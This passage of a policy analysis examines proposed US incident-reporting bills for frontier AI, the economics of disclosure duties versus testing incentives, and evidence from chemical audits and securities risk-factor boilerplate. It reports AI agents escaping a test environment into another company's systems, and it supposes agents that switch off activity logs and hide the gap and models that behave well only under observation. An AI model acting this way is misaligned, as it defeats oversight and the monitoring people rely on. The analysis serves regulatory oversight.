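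The state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but it seems the FRONTIER Act would have. Under the Act, agents that leave a sealed test environment and enter another company's systems would seem to be out of their developer's control. The evaluation exemption would not help OpenAI, because it applies only to deception. If OpenAI had good reason to suspect its agents by July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, its report would have been due on July 19, two days before OpenAI told the public. The July release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office announcing the bill included a statement calling the incident "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

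The weak point is that the bill does not define "loss of control". An agent that switches off its activity log escapes monitoring for a while, but staff can still shut it down. This is not reportable under this trigger if loss of control means that the developer cannot stop the model, but every missing log may be reportable if the term includes any successful evasion of a safeguard. The two readings could easily differ by thousands of reports a year.

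Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to amend and vote on it in September and wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Such language could settle whether an escape from a test environment counts as loss of control. But in September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting action by two House committees, with nothing recorded after the day it was introduced.

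If Congress passes the bill, its definitions could largely replace the state ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a clause that would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in this area, and lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas drafted a bill with broader reporting triggers, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (text dated June 23, 2026). It would apply to models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as posing significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers would have seven days to report after they know, or reasonably believe, that reportable activity has occurred. The Secretary could shorten that period and would have to require faster reports of imminent or ongoing risks.

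The first trigger covers behavior "expressing that the model is attempting" to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access. The behavior doesn't have to cause harm. An agent that switches off its log and conceals the gap would clearly qualify. It is harder to classify an agent that openly disables logging to save disk space, because it has defeated a safeguard without expressing any wish to get around one.

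Moran's bill narrows the evaluation exemption for this trigger. A developer need not report the behavior if all of these conditions hold:

- The behavior arose solely through an evaluation designed to elicit it.
- The model was not in production deployment.
- The behavior does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act have only a version of the first condition, so their deception trigger excludes such a result even if it strongly suggests that customers' copies would do the same. Under Moran's bill, a result is reportable if it provides evidence about real use.

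A developer must also report a near miss, meaning a serious incident that was reasonably likely and failed to happen only because of luck, such as a third party's intervention or a user's lack of bad intent. The near-miss clause does not apply if the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. This exception is sensible because safeguards routinely prevent harm, while officials can infer from a near miss avoided by luck that the safeguards were inadequate.

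The bill also bars anyone from introducing a report as evidence against the developer that filed it or obtaining it through legal discovery. Governments may not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to risks to national security or public safety and for enforcing the reporting duty. Plaintiffs and prosecutors can still pursue the underlying conduct with evidence they obtain independently.

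| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Evaluation exemption | Deception only, if the test was designed to elicit it | Evasion, deception and similar behavior, if three conditions hold |
| Near misses | Only if they meet another trigger, such as loss of control | Yes, if luck prevented serious harm |
| Limits on using reports against the developer | None in the reporting section | Yes, with exceptions |
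| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million, for each day | $2 million, for each day |

As of December 2026, Congress has enacted neither bill.

### Too many reports

Low triggers with no exemption could produce many reports. If an agent disables its log 100 times a day and each episode meets a trigger, its developer must file 36,500 reports a year. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer, but the fees it authorizes cover only company registration, not this review. Both bills also penalize developers for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly, the same imbalance that leads banks in the crying-wolf model to report everything.

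The best reply is to let companies aggregate their reports, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and both bills leave room for that. Moran's bill directs the Secretary to minimize duplication and undue burden, and it provides for supplemental reports as new information emerges. On a natural reading, the developer would file one full account of the log problem and then send updated counts. The FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports and lets the Under Secretary set reporting formats and procedures. Monthly counts would also show the rise in frequency, which an exemption would hide.

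The number of companies is also small. If 20 developers each filed a report every week, the agency would receive 1,040 a year, about 6% of the yearly average at the FDA's cancer and blood-disease office under a rule that exempted listed events.

The objection is harder to answer where a trigger has no test of seriousness. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours if an employee opened a file of model weights without permission and then closed it. But that would be a fault in one trigger, and limiting the trigger to access that creates a real risk of theft would fix it.

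Moran's bill requires developers to report some capabilities as well as events, which raises a different problem. One trigger covers capabilities that could materially help an attacker carry out serious cyberattacks, and each new model from a leading developer will probably meet it. A capability does not recur the way an escape does, so a second report of the same capability at the same level adds almost nothing. The argument for reporting only what is new is therefore strongest for capabilities, provided that developers must report again when a capability grows.

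### Rewarding models and developers that hide behavior

If every escape leads to a federal report, a developer has good reason to train its models not to escape. But it can penalize only the attempts it detects. The training may produce a model that has stopped trying, or one that tries only when nobody is likely to notice. Reports would fall in either case, and an official counting them could not tell which had happened. A developer might also hide escapes itself, or define them so that they do not have to be reported.

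Supporters of a severity threshold have to concede that exempting disclosed behavior would relieve some of this pressure. Once a developer has listed a behavior precisely, it can acknowledge further episodes without harm to itself, so it has less reason to train the model in ways that hide them. But the exemption does nothing for behavior the developer has not yet listed, and a vague listing removes the pressure to fix the behavior along with the pressure to hide it. Developers also have commercial reasons to train away embarrassing behavior under any reporting rule, since customers do not want agents that break out of their test environments.

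The reporting triggers can address part of the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, deception that the developer discovers outside a purpose-built test is reportable if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that has learned to behave well only under observation would be expected to deceive in this way. The bill also lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, so an employee could report what the company had not, though the sponsors' summary mentions no protection for an employee who does. Neither provision helps if the model conceals its behavior so well that nobody finds it, which is a reason to pair any threshold with a duty to search.

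Making reports cheaper for the developer also discourages hiding, and Moran's bill does this by limiting how reports can be used. Suppose the limits cut the cost of a report from $200,000 to $20,000, and a developer faces the maximum fine of $2 million for one day of failing to report. Hiding an episode would then save it money on average only if the chance of discovery were below 1%, down from 10% before the limits. Cheaper reports also give a developer less reason to write a long list under a disclosure-relative threshold, because each exemption saves it less.

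The limits could also weaken the agency's response to reports. Suppose reports show that one developer's agents keep escaping. The bill forbids the government to use that information to regulate the developer but allows the government to use it to prevent a risk to public safety. An order to improve the test environment arguably does both. A developer that expected officials to rely on the public safety exception would feel much less protected by the limits and would have more reason to stay quiet.

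## The case for protecting discovery first

A developer can report only what it knows, so it can avoid reports by knowing less. People who put discovery first think this is the main danger in any reporting rule. *Exploration*, meaning the testing and monitoring a developer does to find behaviors it does not yet know about, is expensive and mostly voluntary. If each discovery brings a filing, an inquiry and perhaps a lawsuit, the developer has a reason to explore less. Nobody then learns of the hazards it would have found, including the people who could have fixed them. People who hold this view treat whether to exempt disclosed behavior as a secondary question, because a reporting threshold applies only to behavior that somebody has found, with or without the exemption.

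The damage would also be hard to detect, because a test that nobody ran leaves no trace, whereas a developer that hides an incident leaves records and employees who may talk about it.

### What a test is worth to a developer

Suppose a test costs a developer $10,000 and has a 0.3 chance of finding a hazard. Knowing about the hazard is worth $60,000, because the developer can fix the model before customers run into trouble. In thousands of dollars, let k be the cost of the test, p the chance of a finding, V the value of knowing, and d the cost that a reporting duty adds to each finding. The test is then worth

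p × (V − d) − k.

Without a duty, the test's expected value to the developer is 0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8, so the developer runs it. With a duty that lowers the value of each finding by 50, the expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 10 = −7, and the developer skips the test. If the rule-maker cuts that burden to 20, the test is worth 2 and the developer runs it. The decision switches when the burden per finding, d, equals V − k/p, which is about 27 here.

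That limit falls quickly as hazards become rarer. If the chance of a finding is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the developer stops testing once the duty costs more than 10. At 0.1, it would not run the test even without a duty. So a reporting duty discourages searches for rare hazards first, and the most dangerous AI behavior may well be rare.

The calculation assumes that the developer pays for a report only if it tests. But a hazard can also come to light by itself. Let m be the chance that this happens and that the developer then has to report the hazard anyway. Only part of the duty's cost is now a consequence of testing, and the test is worth

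p × (V − (1 − m) × d) − k.

If m is 0.6, a duty costing 50 leaves the test worth 2 rather than −7. If the hazard is certain to come out, the duty has no effect on testing. Somebody will probably catch an agent that switches off its activity log in customers' offices, so a duty to report the behavior should do little to discourage looking for it. The duty most discourages testing for behavior that only a deliberate search would reveal, such as sabotage that a model attempts only in unusual circumstances.

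### How a vague listing changes the calculation

A disclosure-relative threshold that accepts vague wording also removes almost all the burden that a discovery places on the developer. The developer can write that its model "may take unexpected actions", and the test is worth 8 again. The values in the table are then the same as in the simpler case, in which the hazard does not become known on its own.

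| Rule | Duty's cost per finding | Value of the test | Does the developer test? | What the agency learns from reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0 | 8 | Yes | Nothing |
| Duty at full cost | 50 | −7 | No | Nothing |
| Duty with cheaper reporting | 20 | 2 | Yes | Each hazard found |
| Duty that a vague listing removes | About 0 | 8 | Yes | Nothing |

The agency learns nothing if the reporting duty keeps its full burden or if a vague listing removes it. The public may still be better off when a vague listing removes the duty, because the developer runs the test and can then repair the model. This is the best argument for tolerating vague listings, but it depends on the developer fixing what it finds, and outsiders cannot check that if nobody tells them about the finding. Making reporting less burdensome keeps the testing and also informs the agency.

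A vague listing can also discourage testing. Before anyone at the company has seen the agent switch off its log, a warning about "unexpected actions" is uninformative but honest. Once staff have a transcript of the agent doing it, the same warning looks like concealment, and an official or a judge may refuse to accept it. The developer would then lose its exemption because it had tested the agent.

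Suppose again that the hazard has a 0.6 chance of coming out by itself. With no exemption, the test is worth 2. Suppose instead that a vague listing protects the developer only as long as the developer knows nothing more specific. The developer then pays nothing if the hazard comes out by surprise, but pays the full 50 if a test finds it first. This makes the test worth −7, so the exemption discourages testing more than having no exemption would. If officials would accept the vague listing even after the discovery, the test would be worth 8.

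A rule-maker can avoid rewarding ignorance by refusing vague listings from the start. The developer then has to report a hazard that emerges unexpectedly, so it gains less by staying ignorant.

### When a duty to disclose reduces testing

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for companies selling a product whose quality buyers cannot see. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) gives an early model, in which a seller can test its product for free and in secret. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding something. Sellers with good results disclose them to escape suspicion, then those with fairly good results do the same, and so on until only those with the worst results stay silent, a process economists call *unraveling*.

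If sellers have a duty to disclose all test results and buyers trust them to obey it, buyers assume that a silent seller has not tested and treat its product as average. A seller can then choose not to test without buyers suspecting that it is hiding bad results. The duty can therefore leave buyers knowing less, even when testing costs nothing. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of this research, Dranove and Jin (2010) give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

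Less testing is not always a loss, however. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that sellers who may keep silent spend too much on acquiring information, and that requiring them to disclose it is socially desirable. Buyers, he finds, may need the freedom to keep silent in order to have a reason to look for useful information.

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) uses the example of a house that may stand on underground water to explain the result for sellers. With invented numbers, suppose the house is worth 100 if it is dry and 60 if it is wet. If the buyer knows about the water and treats it, a wet house is worth 70 after the cost of treatment. The chance of water is 30%, so an unsurveyed house sells for 88.

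With a duty to disclose, a survey raises the average price from 88 to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91, so the seller will pay up to 3 for it, which is also its value to society. Without the duty, a seller who finds water stays silent and gets at most 88, while one who finds none shows buyers the report and gets 100. The survey is then worth at least 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 to the seller, even though it benefits society only when wet houses are treated, and the buyers of those houses never learn about the water. In this model, a disclosure duty mostly discourages sellers from searching for good news to advertise.

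The result depends on the seller and the buyer starting with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat instead assume that sellers already have some idea how likely water is. When a survey is useful mainly for repairing damage, sellers who expect bad news avoid it so that buyers will think their houses are better than they are. Sellers of good houses pay for surveys that nobody needs. The duty therefore leads to too little investigation where problems are most likely. This version seems closer to the situation of AI developers, who usually have hints from training, early tests and their own staff's use of a model.

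Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a duty to disclose only after the sale. Sellers would investigate more than if they had to disclose before the sale, but less than if they could stay silent, and the buyer would still learn about the water in time to treat it. A comparable AI rule would let a developer finish an investigation and begin repairs before reporting in full. This delay would be harder to justify if customers were already running the agent.

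### The effect of liability and enforcement

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply the same reasoning to dangerous products. A firm does not know how much harm its product will do, but can pay to find out. It then sets a price, and consumers decide whether to buy after considering either the disclosed harm or the firm's silence. If π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers expect harm h, and E means an average, finding out under a duty to disclose is worth

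E[π(h)] − π(E[h]).

The first term is the firm's average profit if it learns the harm and tells buyers, and the second is its profit if everyone expects average harm. If the firm has a right to silence, it gains by revealing good results and hides bad ones, so information is worth more to it.

In one example, a product costs nothing to make, and its harm is either 0 or 8 with equal probability. The keenest buyer would pay 10 for a harmless version, and demand falls linearly with price. If buyers expect harm h, the firm's maximum profit is (10 − h)²/4. This is 25 for a product known to be harmless, 1 for one known to be harmful, and 9 when buyers expect the average harm of 4. With a duty to disclose, a test raises the firm's expected profit from 9 to (25 + 1)/2 = 13, so the test is worth 4 to the firm.

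Suppose that half of all firms would test if they could keep silent. The silent firms would then be those that did not test and those that found harm. Buyers would expect harm of about 5.3 from a silent firm, which would earn about 5.4. A test would therefore be worth 0.5 × (25 − 5.4), or about 9.8, to a firm that could keep silent. Its value to society, if the results become public, is 8. Polinsky and Shavell prove that with a straight-line demand curve, a firm under a duty to disclose captures half of the social value, which is 4 here. A test costing 6 would be worth running for society, but a firm that had to disclose the result would skip it.

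A developer with the right to stay silent will run a test it would otherwise skip, but half of the results will stay hidden. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory disclosure or a right to silence can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

A duty to disclose bad news no longer discourages testing if firms must compensate consumers for all harm, however careful the firms were (*strict liability*). Consumers then don't need to worry about the risk, so bad news does not reduce demand. If consumers can reduce the harm by taking precautions, the firm may even want to warn them, because it shares in the savings. Liability for carelessness alone has no such effect in the paper's model, because firms take enough care to escape it. Strict liability would work less well for the worst AI risks, because no company could pay for a large enough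 catastrophe.

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models an agency that sometimes detects hidden test results and fines the firm. Stricter enforcement reduces hiding but also reduces testing, for two reasons. First, a test is less valuable if the firm cannot safely hide a bad result. Second, when the public trusts the agency to catch firms that hide results, people think better of a silent firm, so the firm loses less by not testing. Stricter monitoring can therefore make society worse off even if monitoring is free and some firms still hide results.

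Their model also implies that a firm required to report everything honestly will test only if it expects to earn more by testing than by selling the product untested. Suppose a product has a 70% chance of proving good, and the firm will earn 100 if it proves good and nothing if it proves bad. A firm that tests earns 70 on average, before the cost of the test. If it can already earn 80 by selling the product untested, it has no commercial reason to test. An AI developer whose product sells well on reputation is in much the same position.

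These models are about what buyers learn, so they apply only partly to incident reports. An AI developer that reports confidentially to a state agency need not lose customers. The main burdens it faces are inquiries, penalties and staff time, which confidentiality and limits on how officials use reports can reduce. The models fit system cards better, because customers and competitors read the cards.

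### Evidence from chemicals and environmental audits

American chemical companies have long had a reporting duty that depends on what they know. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that one of its chemicals presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. Section 8(e) does not require the company to run any tests.

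The section also exempts a company from reporting if it has "actual knowledge" that the agency "has been adequately informed". This is close to a disclosure-relative threshold, but it is much narrower than an exemption for anything the company has published. The agency itself must have adequate information, and the company must know that it does, so a general warning on a label would hardly qualify.

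In 1991 the EPA started a Compliance Audit Program for companies that had failed to report. A company that joined searched its files for studies it should have submitted and paid a fixed penalty for each one, up to a total of $1 million. Participants handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports.

The number is good evidence that companies had been withholding information and that many of them would come forward once they knew the most they would have to pay. It is weaker evidence about whether a duty to report discourages testing. The studies already existed, so companies had kept testing their chemicals despite the duty. But they had broken it thousands of times without being caught, which made it close to a right to silence, and the theory predicts plenty of testing under such a right. The cap may also have inflated the total, because a company that had reached $1 million could add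 doubtful studies at no further cost.

Other evidence on chemicals fits better with the fear that companies will test too little. Companies that want to make a new chemical must notify the EPA and include any test data they have, but they generally don't have to run tests. The Government Accountability Office reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that, by the EPA's estimate, only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could require tests on chemicals already in use, but by then it had done so for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 that were on the market when its reviews began in 1979. Testing is expensive, though, and many companies might have skipped it even without a duty to hand over the results.

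Environmental audits, in which a company checks whether its own plants obey the law, raise the same problem. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, start from the complaint that companies audit too little because they fear officials will use the findings against them. They propose making fines depend on how hard the company looked. Officials often cannot observe that effort, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest substitutes, such as whether the company disclosed the violation itself and whether it had fixed violations it did not disclose.

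The EPA has rewarded companies for looking for their own violations since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that discloses and corrects a violation can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine if it found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, or 75% of it otherwise. The extra 25% is in effect a reward for looking. Under the 2000 version of the policy, the company has 21 days to disclose the violation and generally 60 days to correct it. It may also have to repay any money it saved by breaking the law.

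Companies have used the policy often, but mostly to disclose minor violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found by other means. The typical self-disclosed violation was relatively harmless, often a failure in record-keeping or reporting. Companies may have looked mainly where they expected to find little, or they may have disclosed the minor violations they found and withheld the rest.

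Leniency also seems to work better alongside inspections. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In the earlier calculation, inspections raise the chance that a problem comes out anyway, while immunity lowers the penalty for reporting it. Their later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance. All these studies rely on observed disclosures, and none can count the audits that companies decided not to run.

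### AI rules that reward not looking

Researchers have raised the same concern about AI. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers share safety information with governments, other developers and independent experts. They warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. But they also expect the outside scrutiny that comes with reporting to give careless developers a reason to invest more in safety. They do not estimate the size of either effect.

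The proposed remedies would make a finding less damaging to the developer. One is a safe harbor for developers that take part, modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation. Another is to remove developers' names from some of the information that competitors receive, though government would normally still see the names.

Arnold and Llerena point out that if a reporting duty applies only when a developer assesses risk, and no minimum standard exists for that assessment, the developer gains by skipping it or doing it badly. The state laws come close to this when they require large developers to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also describe in their published frameworks how they assess that risk, so one that did no assessments would have to explain why. But each developer writes its own framework, and a shallow assessment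 produces a summary with little in it.

The state laws' evaluation exemption is only a partial answer, because it protects deliberate tests for deception but not other ways of finding it, such as reading the logs of ordinary work. A developer that wanted to avoid reports could therefore run many contrived tests and monitor real use very little. Letting companies anonymize their aggregated reports, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, would weaken the incentive to do this, because no developer would suffer for finding more than its competitors.

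### The case for minimum testing duties

Less burdensome reporting makes a developer more willing to test, but it won't lead a developer to run a test that would not be commercially worthwhile even without a duty to report. The alternative is to require the test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if government could perfectly control how much information firms gather, it should also make them disclose all of it, since a duty to disclose could no longer reduce testing. Arnold and Llerena think that minimum requirements can remove the incentive to skip assessments.

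A developer that is required to run a test still has some control over how well the test works. In the original example, a developer that must spend 10 on testing in any case gains 60 from each finding and pays 50 to report it. Each finding leaves it 10 better off than finding nothing, so it would prefer the test to succeed. If reporting cost 80, each finding would leave it 20 worse off, and it would prefer a test that found nothing. It could choose easy scenarios or stop early while still meeting the letter of the rule. A testing duty therefore works much better if reporting a finding costs the developer less than the finding is worth to it.

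Regulators also have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. Such gaps would be more serious for AI, because models change faster than bicycles and a test that suits a chatbot may miss what an agent does with access to company systems. A rule could instead set a minimum budget or number of staff hours and let the developer choose the tests, but the developer could then more easily meet the minimum with tests unlikely to find anything.

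Some proposals would have developers register each test before running it, as drug companies do with clinical trials, so that officials could see who had tested. A register is useful if testing is compulsory, because it reveals missing tests, but it may backfire if testing is voluntary. In the model in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the audience is never worse off, and sometimes better off, when it cannot see whether a firm is gathering evidence. The firm would like to commit itself to gathering none, but if nobody can see and evidence costs little enough, it gathers evidence anyway. A public register would let the firm prove that it had not done so.

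Even a good minimum covers only the hazards that somebody thought of when writing it. Any test beyond the minimum remains the developer's choice, and with a reporting cost of 50, a test like the one in the example is still worth −7.

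## Does an exemption for disclosed risks produce boilerplate? Evidence from securities filings

American companies gain legal protection by warning investors in advance about what could go wrong. They have had this incentive since 1995, long enough for researchers to measure what they write in response. The earlier calculations used a hypothetical developer that lists behaviors vaguely because doing so has little downside. Annual reports show how far real companies do the same.

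### How a warning protects a company

Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 because it feared that lawsuits were discouraging managers from telling investors what they expected. Shareholders generally cannot recover their losses from a mistaken forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. The company need not have named the factor that actually changed it. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, explain that courts also let a company refer back to warnings in its filings, so one list of warnings can protect the forecasts in a year of press releases and investor calls.

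Congress tried to stop companies from filing warnings indiscriminately by stating in its report on the act that boilerplate would not be enough to protect them. Courts have also refused to protect companies whose warnings stayed the same while their risks changed.

The lists of risks were voluntary for most companies until 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required most public companies to include a "risk factors" section in their annual reports. Quarterly reports have to give only material changes from the risks disclosed in the last annual report.

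The safe harbor resembles an exemption for listed behavior, since a broad warning written in advance can reduce a company's later liability. But it protects the company from liability for its predictions and does not excuse it from reporting what happened. Since December 2023, for example, a severity threshold has required most companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, even if they had warned of cyberattacks for years.

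Another difference is that investors read a company's risk factors and may value its shares lower if the disclosures are vague. An agency that receives confidential incident reports does not penalize vagueness in this way. In this respect, an AI developer would probably be more tempted to write vague disclosures than a company subject to securities law.

### Longer lists, and more careful ones

Nelson and Pritchard compared 181 companies at high risk of a securities lawsuit with 112 at low risk, using annual reports from 1996 to 2010. The high-risk companies had the most to gain from the safe harbor, and their median risk section grew from 265 words to 6,602. The low-risk companies' median never exceeded 600 words while the sections were voluntary. It jumped in 2005 but usually stayed below half the high-risk median.

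To measure copying, they split each text into overlapping three-word sequences and compared consecutive years:

resemblance = sequences in both texts ÷ sequences in either text.

Suppose a system card changes "the model may take unexpected actions" to "the model may switch off logs". Each phrase has four three-word sequences. They share only "the model may", one of seven distinct sequences, so their resemblance is 1/7, or 0.14. The median resemblance between a company's text and its own text from the year before was about 0.61 for the high-risk companies and 0.77 for the low-risk ones. The median for two different companies was 0.01, so companies were largely reusing their own text.

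But the companies with the most to gain from protection reused less text, and while the lists were voluntary, they also wrote more readable warnings. This counts against the simplest prediction, that exemptions produce boilerplate. Under a rule that officially refused boilerplate, companies with a stronger incentive wrote warnings that were more careful as well as longer. Some of the difference may be due to the type of company rather than the incentive, since a business that attracts lawsuits probably also changes faster and has more to update.

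Companies added warnings when their risk of a lawsuit rose and did not remove them when it fell. Nelson and Pritchard had expected this, because keeping an old warning does a company almost no harm. A developer exempt from reporting behavior it has already listed would have the same reason to keep every entry, even after fixing the fault.

The protection may also have encouraged some candor. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared companies that had listed their risks voluntarily with companies that started only when the SEC required it (summarized in HKUST 2022). The late starters then published more forecasts, which the researchers attribute to managers feeling safer from lawsuits once they had a list of warnings in place. This somewhat supports the argument that an exemption rewards early disclosure. But managers are often glad to share forecasts, and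 AI developers may be less eager to disclose that a model deceives its users.

### Whether investors learn anything from the lists

Some risk factors are as uninformative as critics say. In 2009 the gunmaker Remington Arms warned of economic downturns, weather, acts of God and "additional risks and uncertainties not currently known to us", a phrase that covers any risk the company had not identified.

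*The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) quotes that example but finds that the lists are informative on average. The study covered 9,076 annual reports from fiscal years 2005 to 2008, in which the risk section averaged 4,902 words, about a tenth of the document. Companies with more debt devoted more of the section to financial risk, and companies with more volatile shares devoted more of it to risks of their own business.

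They then found that the previous year's text and a company's finances together predicted about 80% of the variation in how much companies disclosed. When a company disclosed more than predicted, its shares tended to do worse in the days around publication and to be more volatile over the following year. So investors seemed to learn mostly from the part of the text they could not have predicted.

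Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) found in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* that specific warnings moved prices more. To measure specificity, they used software to count the names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divided the count by the length of the section. To validate the measure, they asked accounting students to rate a sample of texts, and the students' ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores. In 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, companies used about five such terms per 100 words. The lists of risks grew longer over those years, but the number of specific terms did not rise in proportion.

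Specificity had a small effect on prices. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of price movement in the three days around publication, when the average movement was 4%. A second test used reports by Morgan Stanley analysts, who give a best and a worst case for each company as well as a main forecast. A wide gap between the two cases should mean that the main forecast is more likely to miss. In 627 observations, this held for companies with highly specific risk factors but not for those with vague ones.

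Hope and colleagues also found that companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specific disclosures, presumably to avoid helping competitors. The link between specificity and price movements was statistically significant only among companies that reported no research and development spending. This is discouraging for AI, since the leading developers spend heavily on research and compete closely.

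The length of a risk disclosure seems to be a poor guide to its content. Duke University's *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (2022) reports that the premium investors pay to insure against swings in share prices was related to whether companies added or removed individual risk factors, but not to how many words they wrote.

The lists have also become less useful over time. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that share, option and bond prices reacted significantly less to unexpected risk disclosures from 2009 to 2014 than from 2006 to 2008. The link between the disclosures and a company's later risk of bankruptcy also weakened. The decline came mainly from newly added warnings rather than accumulated old text. This fits the idea that companies had already listed their main risks and were adding remote ones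 for protection, but it doesn't prove it, because investors were probably unusually alert to news about risk around the 2008 financial crisis.

### Whether vague wording pays in court

These studies measure what investors learn, but whether companies benefit from notice-dumping depends on how judges and regulators treat it. *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a review by the law firm Katten, calls it "well settled" that a warning that could apply to any company is not enough, though judges' actual decisions look rather different.

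*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) provides the most direct test. For the 2018 version, the researchers read more than 500 court opinions on requests to dismiss lawsuits over forecasts. One judge dismissed a suit against Motorola partly because the company's warnings ran to more than eight pages. Another approved wording because it was "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had already accepted. Judges who found warnings inadequate most often did so because the company had left out a material risk, and a longer or vaguer list helps companies avoid such omissions.

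They then took 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which the judge explicitly ruled on the warnings, and matched them with 231 annual reports. In a separate sample of 33,725 company-years, they identified which risk factors had drawn an SEC comment letter (about 5%). They compared risk sections on length, specificity (measured much as Hope and colleagues did) and the share of text in sentences full of phrases common in the same industry. The table compares companies at the 75th and 25th percentiles of each measure.

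| Feature of the risk factors | Chance that a judge finds them inadequate | Chance of an SEC letter about them |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 7.6% lower | No clear difference |
| Less specific | 13.7% lower | No clear difference after accounting for standard wording |
| More standard wording | No clear difference | About 0.5% lower |

Judges were more favorable to vague warnings and to long ones, and the SEC was slightly more favorable to warnings that resembled those of a company's competitors. In court, vagueness had a larger effect than length. The effect of length weakened after controlling for which topics a company covered, so longer warnings may help partly because they include more risks.

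The SEC's letters also encouraged longer lists of risks. In a random sample of 200 letters about risk factors, the SEC asked companies to add a risk in 57 and to remove one in only 7. If officials notice missing risks more easily than useless ones, lists will grow even when nobody intends to hide anything.

The published version of the study adds that once a judge accepts a company's wording, other companies in the industry borrow it more often, and that rulings lead them to lengthen their lists of risks. Similarly, if an agency accepted "may take unexpected actions" as one AI developer's disclosure of a risk, other developers could soon copy the phrase into their system cards.

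Cazier and colleagues warn that these are correlations. A company may write specifically because it already has a problem to describe, and the judge may be reacting to that problem rather than to the wording. The sample also contains only companies that shareholders sued and judges whose opinions were published. Even so, the pattern would be hard to explain if the system penalized boilerplate as Congress intended.

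A rough calculation shows how much vagueness could be worth. Suppose a company has a 2.2% chance each year of a lawsuit over its forecasts, about the cutoff for the riskiest tenth of companies in Nelson and Pritchard's model. If an unfavorable ruling would cost it $50 million, and vague wording really does reduce the chance of one by 13.7 percentage points, the wording is worth 0.022 × 0.137 × $50 million, or about $150,000 a year, far more than it costs to write.

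Over ten years that is about $1.5 million, or 0.24% of the value of a company worth $640 million, a typical size in the sample that Campbell and colleagues used. A slightly lower share price would cancel the gain, so vague disclosure is profitable only if investors barely penalize it. An AI developer filing confidential reports would face no such share-price penalty.

Companies may be able to inform investors without giving up much legal protection by adding figures rather than names. In the court study, the penalty for being specific came mostly from naming people, places and organizations, while investors in the study by Hope and colleagues responded mostly to numbers, especially sums of money and dates. These are secondary results from different samples, but they suggest that a rule requiring rates and dates might meet less resistance than one requiring names.

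Companies can also use vague wording instead of investigating. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) asks why companies selling shares keep using boilerplate when it can cost them money and attract lawsuits. Its data best fit the explanation that boilerplate lets a company hide sensitive facts or cut short its own investigation, if it is willing to accept those consequences. An AI developer could do the same by listing "unexpected actions" as a risk instead of testing for them.

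### Changes that investors overlook

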